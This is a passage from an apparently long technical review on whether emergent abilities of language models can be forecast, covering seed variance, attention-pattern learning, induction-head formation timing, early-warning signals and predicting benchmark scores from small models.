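These results are good evidence that a turning point can remain under continuous scoring. But the scores climbed gradually after it, so the curve bends there rather than jumping. The value of 2.2 applies only to this corpus and tokenizer, since losses from different corpora are not directly comparable. The team also found the threshold by training models past it, which a forecaster cannot do.

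### Many small jumps in a smooth average

Average loss can fall smoothly even if a model learns each rare fact at a separate threshold. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar account of abilities in general, in which a model either has or lacks each skill and learns the most frequently useful skills first.

Suppose that the *k*th most common skill is needed 1/*k*² times as often as the most common one, and that lacking a skill adds the same amount to the loss each time it is needed. If a model learns the most common skills first, 5.8% of the avoidable loss remains after 10 skills, 3.0% after 20, and 1.5% after 40. Each doubling in the number of skills roughly halves what is left, so the loss follows a smooth curve. But a task that depends on the 15th skill becomes possible all at once when the model learns that skill. This removes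 only 0.27% of the avoidable loss, which is too little to notice in the total.

Michaud and colleagues found the predicted smooth curve when they trained networks on toy data of this kind. The evidence for real language models is more tentative. They grouped a model's predictions into skills by how each prediction would adjust the model's parameters, and the frequencies of these skills roughly followed the required pattern. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory predicts well how the loss falls as models grow, but usually underestimates how quickly it falls with longer training.

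Some tasks need several skills at once. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) describes earlier work showing that skills which each improve smoothly can combine into an ability that appears suddenly, because their success rates multiply. The arithmetic is the same as for the ten-step answer, but here partial credit might not reveal the gradual improvement, since the model may produce nothing that earns credit until it has all the skills. Forecasting such a task from a corpus would require a list of the skills it needs and how common each one is, and no such list exists.

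### Chance differences between training runs

Two models of the same size can also differ by chance, because their starting parameters and the order of their training data depend on a random number called the seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add, using 200 seeds at each model size. The training examples had numbers of up to 35 digits, and the tests used 40 digits. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. The share of successful runs increased gradually with model size.

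Developers usually train only one model of each size, which turns this gradual change into an apparent jump. The success rates below are invented.

| Model size | Runs that learn the skill | Chance that this is the first size to succeed, with one run per size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10% | 10% |
| 2 billion | 30% | 27% |
| 4 billion | 60% | 38% |
| 8 billion | 90% | 23% |

Four developers with the same data and methods could easily report four different emergence points, and about one developer in forty would see no success at any of these sizes.

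When Zhao and colleagues used a continuous score, the loss on each addition's worst token, the runs still divided into successes and failures. Highly successful runs first appeared in models with three layers, so there was also a true minimum size. Most runs succeeded only at larger sizes, so an experiment with one run per size could easily miss that minimum.

Repeating this with large models would be too expensive, so the team approximated it. They took Qwen2.5, an open model with 0.5 billion parameters, replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random numbers, and trained it further on mixtures of news and multiple-choice questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When questions made up 5% of the data, most of the models scored near zero on MMLU. At 10%, they split into a group near zero and a group at or above the 25% expected from guessing. When questions made up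 more than 20% of the data, all of the models scored around 25% or higher. A larger model with 1.5 billion parameters consistently reached that level when questions made up 10% of the data.

A score near zero is worse than guessing and means the model failed to give a valid option. The split therefore mainly reflects whether a model learned the test's format. Still, the experiment connects jumps directly to the data mixture. Near a threshold, the mixing ratio may determine only how likely a model is to learn something.

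### The abrupt learning of attention patterns

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined what changes inside a model when an ability appears. A language model contains many attention heads, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. The team used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size.

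In one task, the prompt contained a sequence of digits and then repeated all but the last. A model passed if it gave the correct last digit the highest probability of any next token. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million passed by the end of training, but some smaller models never did. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, though models of the same size learned it at very different times. The probability of the correct digit, which is a continuous measure, stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. For most of training, checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, or 0.7% of the run.

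The team then tested whether attention was responsible:

1. They took the first checkpoint that passed and the one just before it, and gave both the same prompt.
2. They made one attention head in the earlier checkpoint use the pattern that the same head had in the later one, and measured how much the probability of the correct token changed.
3. They repeated this for every head and selected the 16 with the largest effect, leaving out heads that had merely shifted their attention to the first token.
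4. They transferred the patterns of the selected heads together.

Changing only these patterns gave the earlier checkpoint most of the later one's performance. One of the important heads attended to the previous token and another found the digit to copy, and the model needed both. The earlier checkpoint seems to have already had most of what the task required and lacked only the right attention patterns. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes something similar in models that gradually learned useful internal features before they suddenly mastered a task.

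Experiments with artificial data suggest why these patterns take so long to learn. In one task, models had to predict each cell in a row from a few neighbouring cells in the previous row. With 512 cells per row, they made no progress in 10,000 training steps. With their attention biased towards the correct cells, they began learning after about 100 steps. A longer row made the relevant cells harder to find without making the rule more difficult.

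The study covers only elementary tasks and models with fewer than half a billion parameters. The team chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt they used for the final test, which makes a good result more likely. They also found different examples of the same task became solvable at different times. A benchmark score averages over many examples, so it would probably rise more gradually than the probability for a single prompt.

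A little evidence suggests that training data can make such jumps happen earlier. In one study, 160-million-parameter models trained on artificial sequences before ordinary text tended to learn sooner to repeat a word from earlier in the prompt. They did not consistently learn to continue a pattern sooner, and the study used only four seeds.

### Giving every model the same practice

Training on a type of question can greatly shift the point at which the ability to answer it emerges. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. At the same pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 scored on average 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. By then, some developers had begun adding instructions and question-and-answer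 material to their pretraining data.

To remove this advantage, the researchers trained every model on the same extra data before testing it. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The difference between newer and older models fell to about half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant.

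They then measured how the practice changed emergence in the older models, using the formula

$$\text{accuracy} = r + \alpha \max(0,\ \log C - c_e)$$

*C* is pretraining compute, *r* is the score from guessing, α is the slope and *c*ₑ is the logarithm of the compute at which accuracy starts to rise. The last column shows how well a straight line with no threshold fits accuracy against the logarithm of compute.

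| Practice questions | Emergence point on MMLU (FLOPs) | Variation explained by a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 63% |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 80% |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 91% |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 95% |

The emergence point fell 23-fold, from about the scale of Pythia 6.9B to that of Pythia 410M. The rise also became more gradual and easier to extrapolate. Results for GSM8K were similar. The 64,000 questions amount to roughly 20 million tokens, less than 0.01% of Pythia's pretraining text. A forecaster could easily overlook such a small part of a corpus.

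Changing to the Brier score did not remove the jump on MMLU, as Du and colleagues had also found, but changing the question format made scores rise more smoothly with scale. In the usual format, the model is given four lettered options and picks one. In a cloze test, it is given only the question, and the researchers check which of the four answers it rates as the most likely continuation. The smoother rise on the cloze test suggests that smaller models had learned some of the answers but could not handle the lettered options.

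This may account for part of the threshold that Du and colleagues saw on MMLU. It cannot be the whole explanation, because scores on RACE, a multiple-choice reading test, rose from the start, and GSM8K, which also showed a threshold, has no options to choose from. Du and colleagues attribute the difference between the tests to difficulty.

Forecasting from a model's performance after practice requires suitable practice material, and that performance may differ from what the model can do when a user first asks. But developers usually train a model further before releasing it, so the score after practice is often more relevant.

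The results fit the earlier finding that selecting different web documents could raise a 7-billion-parameter model's MMLU score from near chance to 53%. The number of training FLOPs at which an ability emerges depends on both the task and the training corpus, so the thresholds Wei and colleagues listed for GPT-3 and LaMDA do not apply to models trained on different data.

### Which disagreements matter for a forecast

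Part of the dispute is about the word "emergent". Wei and colleagues require only that small models lack the ability and large ones have it. Schaeffer and colleagues mean a change that is sharp and unpredictable, and Du and colleagues define emergence by loss instead of size. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) interprets the mirage argument as a claim about predictability, since an ability stops being emergent in that sense if a continuous score makes it predictable. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues accept that some discontinuities could be real. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should count as emergent if it jumps under pass-or-fail scoring but improves steadily under a finer score. The answer doesn't change the curves, so a forecaster can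 leave that question open.

A numerical definition does not settle whether sudden jumps are real either. Schaeffer and colleagues used a score from BIG-Bench that divides the total change in performance by the typical change between neighbouring models (the square root of the median squared change). Four models that get 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% have an emergence score of 8.5. Four that get 5%, 5.1%, 5.2% and 90% have a score of 850, although the last step is similar in both families.

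The right score for a forecast depends on how the model will be used. For someone who needs a ten-step calculation to be completely right, the rise from 3% to 60% is a real change. A forecaster can predict it by measuring accuracy on single steps in smaller models and calculating the chance of getting all ten right. Such finer tests can reveal progress in models that score near zero on the full task, but only if there is partial progress to detect. In the digit-copying task, even the probability of the correct token gave little sign that the ability would appear, which also makes it hard to forecast when during training it will do so.

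Because results differ between seeds, a forecast should be a probability. If 60% of training runs at a given size would learn a skill, the best forecast is that the next model of that size has a 60% chance of learning it, and measuring loss more precisely would not improve that forecast. Estimating the percentage requires repeated runs, which developers rarely pay for at large scale.

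## Can the moment an ability appears during training be forecast?

Researchers can forecast when small models will learn one simple ability, copying a pattern from earlier in the prompt. The training settings predict roughly when this ability will appear, and a change inside the model predicts it more precisely shortly beforehand. Nobody has found a comparable early sign for most other abilities. Models learn many simple tasks in a similar order, even from different data, but the order does not predict how long each task will take to learn.

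According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, the question matters for safety because tests of a partly trained model give limited assurance about the finished one if a little more training can produce a new ability.

### How a model copies from its prompt

Suppose a prompt mentions "Marta Keller" and later mentions "Marta" again. "Keller" is a good guess for the next word, even if the name never appeared in the training data. Models make this guess with an induction head, an attention head that completes a repeated pattern: after A, B and then A again, it predicts B. It works together with another head in an earlier layer:

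1. At every position, the earlier head attends to the token just before. The model's internal representation of "Keller" then includes the fact that "Marta" came before it. This is called a previous-token head.
2. When the model reaches the second "Marta", the induction head attends to the token that came after the first one. It finds "Keller" and makes that word more probable.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that one layer is not enough, because "Keller" and the second "Marta" share no information until the first head has run. The digit-copying task that some Pythia models learned abruptly depended on a pair of heads like this.

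Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, offer an explanation for the abruptness. They studied a simplified model that has to use one particular token in a sequence of *T* tokens. At first, the model spreads its attention evenly, so the important token has only 1/*T* of the weight and the model learns from it very slowly. The little it learns makes attending to that token more useful, and more attention then speeds up the learning. The loss barely moves for a long time and then drops sharply. The length of this plateau closely followed the formula

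$$\text{plateau} = 1.51\,\frac{T^{0.99}\,d^{0.49}}{R^{0.99}}$$

where *R* is the number of times the important token appears in the sequence and *d* is how many numbers represent each token. Doubling the length of the sequence doubles the wait, and repeating the important token twice as often halves it.

This formula gives the time of learning from properties of the data, but its constants apply only to this artificial problem and simplified model. When the team trained a standard two-layer model with a common algorithm on a more realistic version of the problem, the exponent of *T* fell to 0.80 and that of *d* rose to 1.29.

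### Predicting the time from the training settings

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Formation of Induction Heads*, derived a formula for when induction heads form in models trained on ordinary text. They trained models with 50 million to 350 million parameters on a billion tokens each, and added six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. To detect induction heads, they gave each checkpoint a random sequence of tokens twice in a row and measured how strongly each head attended from a token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first. This score stays low, rises quickly and levels off, and they counted the start of the rise as the moment of formation.

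Two training settings predicted that moment. One is the batch size *B*, the number of sequences that the model processes before each update, and the other is the context size *C*, the number of tokens in each sequence. The number of updates before the heads form is

$$U = \frac{e^{13.263}}{B^{0.369}\,C^{0.616}}$$

The table compares this formula with the average of three runs for each pair of settings. The fit included these settings.

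| Batch size | Context size | Predicted updates | Observed updates | Tokens processed by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 16,000 | 20,000 | 21 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,800 | 6,700 | 28 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,900 | 3,200 | 53 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,900 | 2,900 | 94 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 | 130 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 810 | 430 million |

By the formula, doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates by about 23%, and doubling the context size cuts it by about 35%. But each update then uses twice as much text, so the model has processed more tokens by the time the heads form.

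Model size made no significant difference. Aoyama and colleagues tested the formula by repeatedly fitting it to 28 of their 35 models and predicting the formation time for the other seven. The formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variation in the logarithm of the formation time. Individual predictions can still be wrong by a third or more, as two rows of the table show.

A model whose heads form earlier is not always better. With a context size of 1,024, batches of more than 64 sequences made the heads form after fewer updates but left the model with a higher final validation loss. The team suspects that very large batches waste data, since every model trained on the same billion tokens and larger batches meant fewer updates.

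The formula has no term for what the text contains. Aoyama and colleagues tested one property of the text, the repetition of pairs of tokens. They selected passages with more or fewer repeated pairs while keeping the batch and context sizes the same. More repetition made the heads stronger but did not make them form sooner.

### Text from which the heads never form

Repetition can also determine whether the heads form at all. To find the minimum amount needed, Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial text from the word-pair statistics of web pages and controlled two properties of it. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the same passage. Reliability is how often the token after a repeat matches the token that followed the earlier appearance. In "the cat sat and the cat left", two of the seven words are repeats, so the frequency is 29%. "Cat" follows "the" both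 times, but "sat" follows the first "cat" and "left" follows the second, so the reliability is 50%.

They trained 60 models on text with different combinations of the two and fitted a boundary:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{0.156}{\text{frequency}^{0.378}}$$

If 1% of tokens are repeats, the same token has to follow about 89% of the time for heads to form. The required reliability falls to about 37% with 10% repeats and to 16% with 90% repeats. These thresholds are approximate because they mark where the formula predicts an attention score of one half. With 10% repeats, heads actually formed at a reliability of 30% but not at 20%.

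Counting repeated pairs would not reveal this difference. Repeated pairs make up 3% of tokens both in text with 30% frequency and 10% reliability and in text with 10% frequency and 30% reliability, but only the second produced induction heads. No model trained at 10% reliability formed them, regardless of how many repeats the text contained.

The heads also failed to form from web text with a context size of 16 or less, where over 95% of passages contained no repeated pair. In other artificial languages, they never formed when the current word gave no information about the next one, although other measures showed partial copying. Close to the boundary between forming and not forming, they formed only if the language also had groups of words that behave alike and, as real languages do, a few very common words and many rare ones.

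Other results conflict on the effect of context size. Muşat and colleagues prove that, for their simplified model, the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the context length. Zucchet and colleagues trained small models to look up one item in a list of pairs, and found that doubling the number of pairs made learning take nearly five times as long. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that a longer context makes the right token harder to find, but also provides more text per update and, in natural language, more repeated pairs. In their experiments the benefits outweighed the added difficulty, while the look-up task mainly isolates that difficulty.

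The lookup experiments also differ on repetition, which made the ability appear up to four times sooner. But too much repetition taught the models shortcuts, such as choosing the most frequent answer in the list, which failed on lists without repetition. A forecaster who measured the effect of context size or repetition on one kind of data could therefore be wrong about even the direction of that effect on another kind.

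### An early sign inside the model

Aoyama and colleagues' formula gives the same prediction for every run with the same settings, although runs with different seeds vary. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) forecast each run separately by watching for the previous-token head, which forms before the induction head.

Howe trained 30 two-layer models on the same artificial language, changing only the random seed. The alarm went off the first time previous-token attention in the first layer reached a score of 0.10. Howe counted the ability as present when the model's advantage in predicting repeated random sequences reached 2 points of loss in two consecutive tests. An advantage of that size makes the right token about seven times as probable.

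The ability appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 steps. In runs where the alarm came earlier, the ability nearly always appeared earlier too, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would mean an identical order). The alarm came a median of 975 steps before the ability appeared, or about 15% of the training up to the ability's appearance.

Howe then used half of the runs to set an interval, from 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and tested it on the other half. The ability appeared within the interval in all 15 of those runs. This is a strong result for a small test, but a method that was right only 82% of the time would still get all 15 right in about one such test in 20.

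The alarm improves on a simple guess, but only to a limited extent. Someone who knew only the range of these results could have guessed 6,525 steps before training started and been wrong by at most 875 steps, or 13%. The alarm narrows the range from 1,750 steps to 300, but it comes after most of the training that precedes the ability is done.

### Why falling loss gives almost no warning

Howe also tried an alarm based on training loss, choosing the best threshold with hindsight. It ranked the runs just as well (correlation 0.977), but its median warning was only 50 steps. In the worst case, the alarm came 25 steps after the ability had appeared.

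The new heads themselves cause a sharp fall in loss. Loss therefore falls earlier in runs where the heads form earlier, so the falls and the abilities occur in nearly the same order across runs. But the loss does not cross the threshold until the heads are already forming. The previous-token head, by contrast, has to form before the induction head, which uses its output.

A rank correlation therefore cannot distinguish a forecast from quick detection. Howe had planned to compare the alarms by correlation alone, but concluded that this was a mistake because warning time also matters. Small early improvements in the model's copying ability had practically no correlation (−0.03) with when the ability fully appeared.

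### False alarms and a language designed to cause them

To measure false alarms, Howe trained 15 models that could not learn to copy, ten because their training text had no repetition and five because they had only one layer. None of them set off the alarm.

Howe then fixed the rule in a public record and tested it on new kinds of runs. The first test used wider models and less repetitive text, and the interval was right for all ten models. The second used a different artificial language, and the interval was right for nine of ten. Neither test produced a false alarm in its three blocked runs.

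However, the alarm could also go off for a model that would never learn to copy. In the original language, each word depended only on the one before it, so a previous-token head was useful only for copying. Howe designed a "trap" language in which the next word also depended on the word before the current one, so a model could use a previous-token head to predict ordinary text as well. Howe trained ten models on a version of this language that made copying impossible to learn, and all ten set off the alarm.

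The new alarm went off only if the previous-token head was present and the model's copying had also improved slightly at the same test. Neither sign was reliable alone, but together they gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. In the ten runs that could learn to copy, the order of the alarms exactly matched the order in which the runs learned it, and the median warning was 1,900 steps.

Further experiments showed that the fixed delay of 975 steps was also unreliable. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model, made the delay 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. In 80 runs with various settings, the alarm came after a median of 84% of the time needed for the ability to appear, whatever that time was. Howe replaced the fixed delay with a multiple:

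$$t_{\text{ability}} \approx 1.19 \times t_{\text{alarm}}$$

The corresponding interval runs from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time. After an alarm at step 5,000, the forecast is step 5,950, with a range of 5,550 to 6,800. This range is four times as wide as the original 300 steps, but the rule works across more settings. It was right for all five models in a blind test at a new learning rate. Nobody has explained why the proportion is so stable.

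### The same signs in public models

Public checkpoints show the same sequence but are too far apart to test the timing. In the five sets of Pythia checkpoints that Howe examined, the previous-token head was clearly present after 1.07 billion tokens, but induction heads were absent. They had formed by the next checkpoint, at 2.1 billion tokens. OLMo-2 had a previous-token head but no copying ability after 1 billion tokens, and the next checkpoint Howe tested was at 21 billion.

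All five Pythia sets changed between the same two checkpoints, as expected from their identical batch and context sizes. Aoyama and colleagues' formula predicts that the heads start to form after about 410 updates, or 0.86 billion tokens, somewhat earlier than Howe measured. The estimate is reasonable for models with 70 million to 410 million parameters, but this is not an independent test of the formula because it was fitted partly to Pythia models.

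An ability can also fade after it appears. The 70-million-parameter Pythia model had an induction score of 0.93 soon after the heads formed, but only 0.36 after 67 billion tokens. Forecasting when an ability first appears is therefore not always enough to predict what the finished model can do.

### The order in which models learn simple tasks

Induction heads are one mechanism, and most tasks need several. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose the "implicit curriculum hypothesis" that models acquire skills in a stable order during pretraining, learning simple skills before the tasks that combine them. They tested it on 91 tasks. Fifty-three were simple, such as copying a word, naming a country's capital or turning "run" into "running". The other 38 combined simple tasks, such as translating "hello" into French and writing the answer in capitals.

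For each model, the researchers recorded the first checkpoint at which accuracy on a task passed 80%, then compared the order of the tasks across models. The rank correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying and simple questions about what a pronoun refers to came early. Switching between upper and lower case came next, followed by word endings, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge. The hardest combined tasks came last or never passed 80%.

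The paper gives the average for 45 pairs of models, but its method description lists only nine models, which would make 36 pairs. The results table includes a tenth, Pythia 2.8B, which brings the number of pairs to 45. Leaving out the tenth model changes the average only to 0.82, so the inconsistency does not affect the conclusion.

Even with a correlation of 0.81, a task's position in a list of 91 typically differs by about 16 places between two models. Some of this is measurement error, since several tasks had 20 or fewer questions and the team tested only about 20 checkpoints per model. Those checkpoints were also many billions of tokens apart, too far to show when induction heads formed.

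Agreement also depends on the definition of emergence. When Liu and colleagues used a fraction of each model's own best score instead of a fixed threshold, the average correlation fell to about 0.5. They argue that the fixed threshold is better because a weak model can reach half its best score without being able to do the task. But a fixed threshold puts every task a model never learns at the end of the list. Part of the agreement may therefore reflect which tasks are hard for all the models, rather than when the models learn the others.

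The evidence that components come first is weaker. In 54 of 76 comparisons, the combined task emerged no earlier than its components. In 19, it emerged before one component, and in three it emerged before both. All three involved finding a first letter, perhaps because the simple version of that task used a whole sentence while the combined versions used a single word. A combined task that a model never learns also counts as coming after its components, which makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy.

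### Different data, similar order

Two of the models, Amber and Crystal, both have 7 billion parameters and come from the LLM360 project, but Crystal's training data had much more code than Amber's, which was mainly ordinary text. The orders in which they learned the tasks correlated at 0.87, nearly the same as the 0.88 between Amber and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2.

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) found a similar regularity in how models predict individual words. They examined more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on two corpora. The predictions of every model, including those of two designs that do not use attention, first resembled the frequencies of single words, then of word pairs, and then of longer sequences. But this pattern concerns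 general prediction and does not show when a model can first do a particular task.

The agreement between Amber and Crystal is consistent with composition affecting the order in which abilities appear. A model that cannot translate "hello" into French will not reliably produce the translation in capitals, whatever its training data. But the comparison does not show that composition determines when abilities appear, because the correlation would still be 0.87 if Crystal had needed ten times as many tokens as Amber for every task.

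The frequency of words and facts in the training data could also produce a stable order. Kandpal and colleagues' document counts were similar across web corpora, so the same words and facts may be common in Amber's and Crystal's data despite their different shares of code. Both mixtures may also contain enough material for nearly all of these simple tasks. A better test would be to remove most of the French from one mixture and check whether translation into French came later in the order. Data can change the timing for harder tests, as the practice questions did for MMLU.

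### Predicting the learning curve of a combined task

Liu and colleagues also predicted how accuracy on a combined task changes during training, without using the model's scores on that task. For every task, they recorded the model's internal activity just before it answered and averaged this activity over the prompts the model answered correctly. They then estimated accuracy on the combined task at each checkpoint from accuracy on other tasks at the same checkpoint, relying most on tasks with similar internal activity.

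The predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation in accuracy over time, depending on the model, with average errors of 7 to 20 percentage points. For translating French into English in capital letters, one model's predicted curve was within about 2 points of the real one on average. When the team predicted from simple tasks alone, average errors rose to 19 to 32 points. The curves of combined tasks evidently share something that those of their component tasks lack, such as the difficulty of doing two things in a row.

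This method fills in a missing curve but does not forecast future performance. An estimate for a checkpoint requires scores on other tasks at that same checkpoint, and the internal activity comes from prompts the model already answers correctly. The team also left out tasks on which accuracy hardly changed, mostly ones the models never learned. Forecasting whether a model will learn a task it cannot yet do at all would require a different method.

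### What a forecast for a harder ability would need

Howe's method depends on knowing which internal change comes before the ability. Earlier research had already identified that change for copying, but nobody has a comparable description of the parts a model must acquire before it can write a working program or plan an attack on a computer network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that internal mechanisms can develop gradually even when an ability appears suddenly, so there may be early signs to find.

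A general-purpose alarm would avoid this requirement, but Howe's attempt to make one failed. It was part of a separate study of grokking, in which a network suddenly begins to solve new examples long after memorising its training examples. The study covered 466 training runs. One statistical signal from inside the networks seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but on new runs it gave false alarms and turned out to mostly detect changes the experimenter had made to the training. Another alarm worked well under normal training, with 10,400 steps of warning, but failed when the training method changed.

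Calibration is another obstacle. To measure the delay, Howe needed dozens of runs, as well as models that could not learn the ability, all on a single consumer graphics card. A leading developer could calibrate an alarm on small models instead of its largest one, but the evidence for the 84% proportion comes from two-layer models and one ability. Nobody knows whether that proportion would hold for a model thousands of times larger.

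Even if it did, the warning would be short. Pythia's induction heads formed within the first 1% of training, so a warning would have come only a few hundred million tokens earlier. If an ability appeared 30 days into a training run with a constant rate of updates, a proportionally early warning would give a developer less than five days to decide what to do.

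## Can small models predict a large model's benchmark score?

Small models can often predict a large model's benchmark score if the developer trains them all on the same data and the small ones can already do a little of the task. Good forecasts are within a few percentage points of the actual score, and a developer can make them before starting the large training run. Tasks on which every small model scores near zero are much harder to forecast, though recent methods have had some success with them.

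### From computation to loss to accuracy

Forecasters usually predict the large model's loss from its size and amount of training data, then predict its accuracy from that loss. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used this method to forecast the scores of two OLMo 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, from a "ladder" of 16 small models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Training all 16 took less than 1% as much computation as training the two larger models.

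The loss in this method covers only the correct answers to the benchmark's questions, not text in general, and is an average per byte instead of per token. For HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short description, the fitted formulas are

$$L = 0.50 + \frac{11.23}{N^{0.20}} + \frac{60.37}{D^{0.26}}$$

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.99 - \frac{0.73}{1 + \exp(-12.74(L - 0.77))}$$

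The first has the same form as the basic scaling law. The second is an S-shaped curve that runs from 26%, about the score from guessing among four options, to 99%. The last column of the table shows how the forecast changes if the real loss is 3% lower than predicted.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Predicted loss | Predicted accuracy | Accuracy if the loss is 3% lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190 million | 3.8 billion | 0.94 | 33% | 36% |
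| 760 million | 76 billion | 0.78 | 61% | 66% |
| 6.9 billion | 3.95 trillion | 0.65 | 86% | 88% |

The same relative error in the loss affects predicted accuracy about twice as much in the steep middle of the curve as at either end. Errors in the two steps can also add up. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, the first step overestimated the 7-billion-parameter model's loss by 7%, which lowered the predicted accuracy by about 6 points. The S-shaped curve was also about 5 points too low at the model's true loss. The combined forecast was therefore 10.4 points below the real score of about 61.5%.

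Most of the forecasts were better than that. The errors were about 2 points or less on four of the eight benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag. Across all eight, they averaged 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. These are good results given that the targets took roughly 80 and 200 times as much computation as the largest model on the ladder.

All these tests used the cloze format, without lettered options. In the lettered format, the small models could only guess, so the ladder could not be used to predict the larger models' scores. The two OLMo models suddenly improved at lettered questions partway through training, at about the same step on every benchmark. Bhagia and colleagues could forecast their final MMLU scores in this format to within half a point, but only by using checkpoints from the first half of the smaller model's training and the first quarter of the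 larger one's. A developer therefore could not use this method to decide whether to start training a model.

### Why accuracy is less regular than loss

A multiple-choice score depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong answer 1%, while a larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The larger model gives the correct answer twice the probability, but it gets the question wrong because it gives the wrong answer a higher probability still.

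In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how the choice of metric affects the correlation between training compute and benchmark results. They calculated this correlation for each question in 12 benchmarks, using five model families. On ARC-Challenge, the log probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. When they compared the correct answer's probability with those of the other options, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high. Scoring each answer as right or wrong lowered that share further. The Brier score is continuous, but it did not restore the correlation because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

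To fix this, Bhagia and colleagues tried predicting a loss that includes the wrong options. The second step became more accurate on average, but the combined forecasts got worse because the new loss varied too little. On PIQA, which has two options per question, guessing gives a loss of 0.69, and a model that gets 83% right has a loss of 0.65. A small error in the predicted loss would therefore cause a large error in the predicted accuracy.

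Benchmark scores also fluctuate during training. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, followed seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters. Over the last fifth of training, the largest model's average score on multiple-choice tests had a standard deviation of 2.9 points across checkpoints. Individual answers kept switching between right and wrong, and larger models were not consistently more stable. Averaging the parameters of neighbouring checkpoints reduced the fluctuations. Without such smoothing, a forecast of a single checkpoint's score could miss by several points even if it predicted the underlying trend exactly.

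Bhagia and colleagues' accuracy predictions for large models tended to be worse on benchmarks where the loss of their largest ladder model varied more between its final checkpoints. The correlation between this variation and the prediction error was 0.82 over ten benchmarks. A developer can measure the variation before training the large model to get some indication of which predictions to distrust.

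### Predictable on some tasks, not on others

Forecasting papers usually report results for a dozen or fewer well-known benchmarks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that accuracy on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as validation loss fell. On the others, accuracy got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped, varied too much to show a pattern, or had no trend.

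They also found that the choice of validation data could reverse a conclusion. The earlier study had trained models on two corpora, C4 (web text) and RedPajama (a broader mixture). On CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage, RedPajama seemed to produce better models at the same validation loss when they measured loss on C4. When they measured the same models' loss on computer code instead, C4 seemed better, although the CoQA scores had not changed.

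Results on the same task can differ between studies. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, accuracy rose and fell in one set of models but followed a clean curve in another. The two studies used some of the same training corpora but different model designs and numbers of answer options. On BoolQ, a test made up of yes-or-no questions, one set of models showed no trend because their losses covered too narrow a range.

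Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They skipped the loss and predicted accuracy directly from training computation *C*:

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

*Q* is accuracy, rescaled so that guessing scores 0, and *A* and α are constants for each benchmark. The law applies to models trained on the same number of tokens per parameter, in this case 20.

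Suppose a model trained with 10²⁰ FLOPs gets 20% of questions right and one trained with 10²¹ gets 40%. The negative logarithms of these scores are 1.61 and 0.92, so ten times the computation multiplies the negative logarithm by 0.57. The law predicts less than 1% at 10¹⁸ FLOPs, 6% at 10¹⁹, 59% at 10²² and 74% at 10²³. Accuracy therefore follows an S-shaped curve even though the formula has only two constants.

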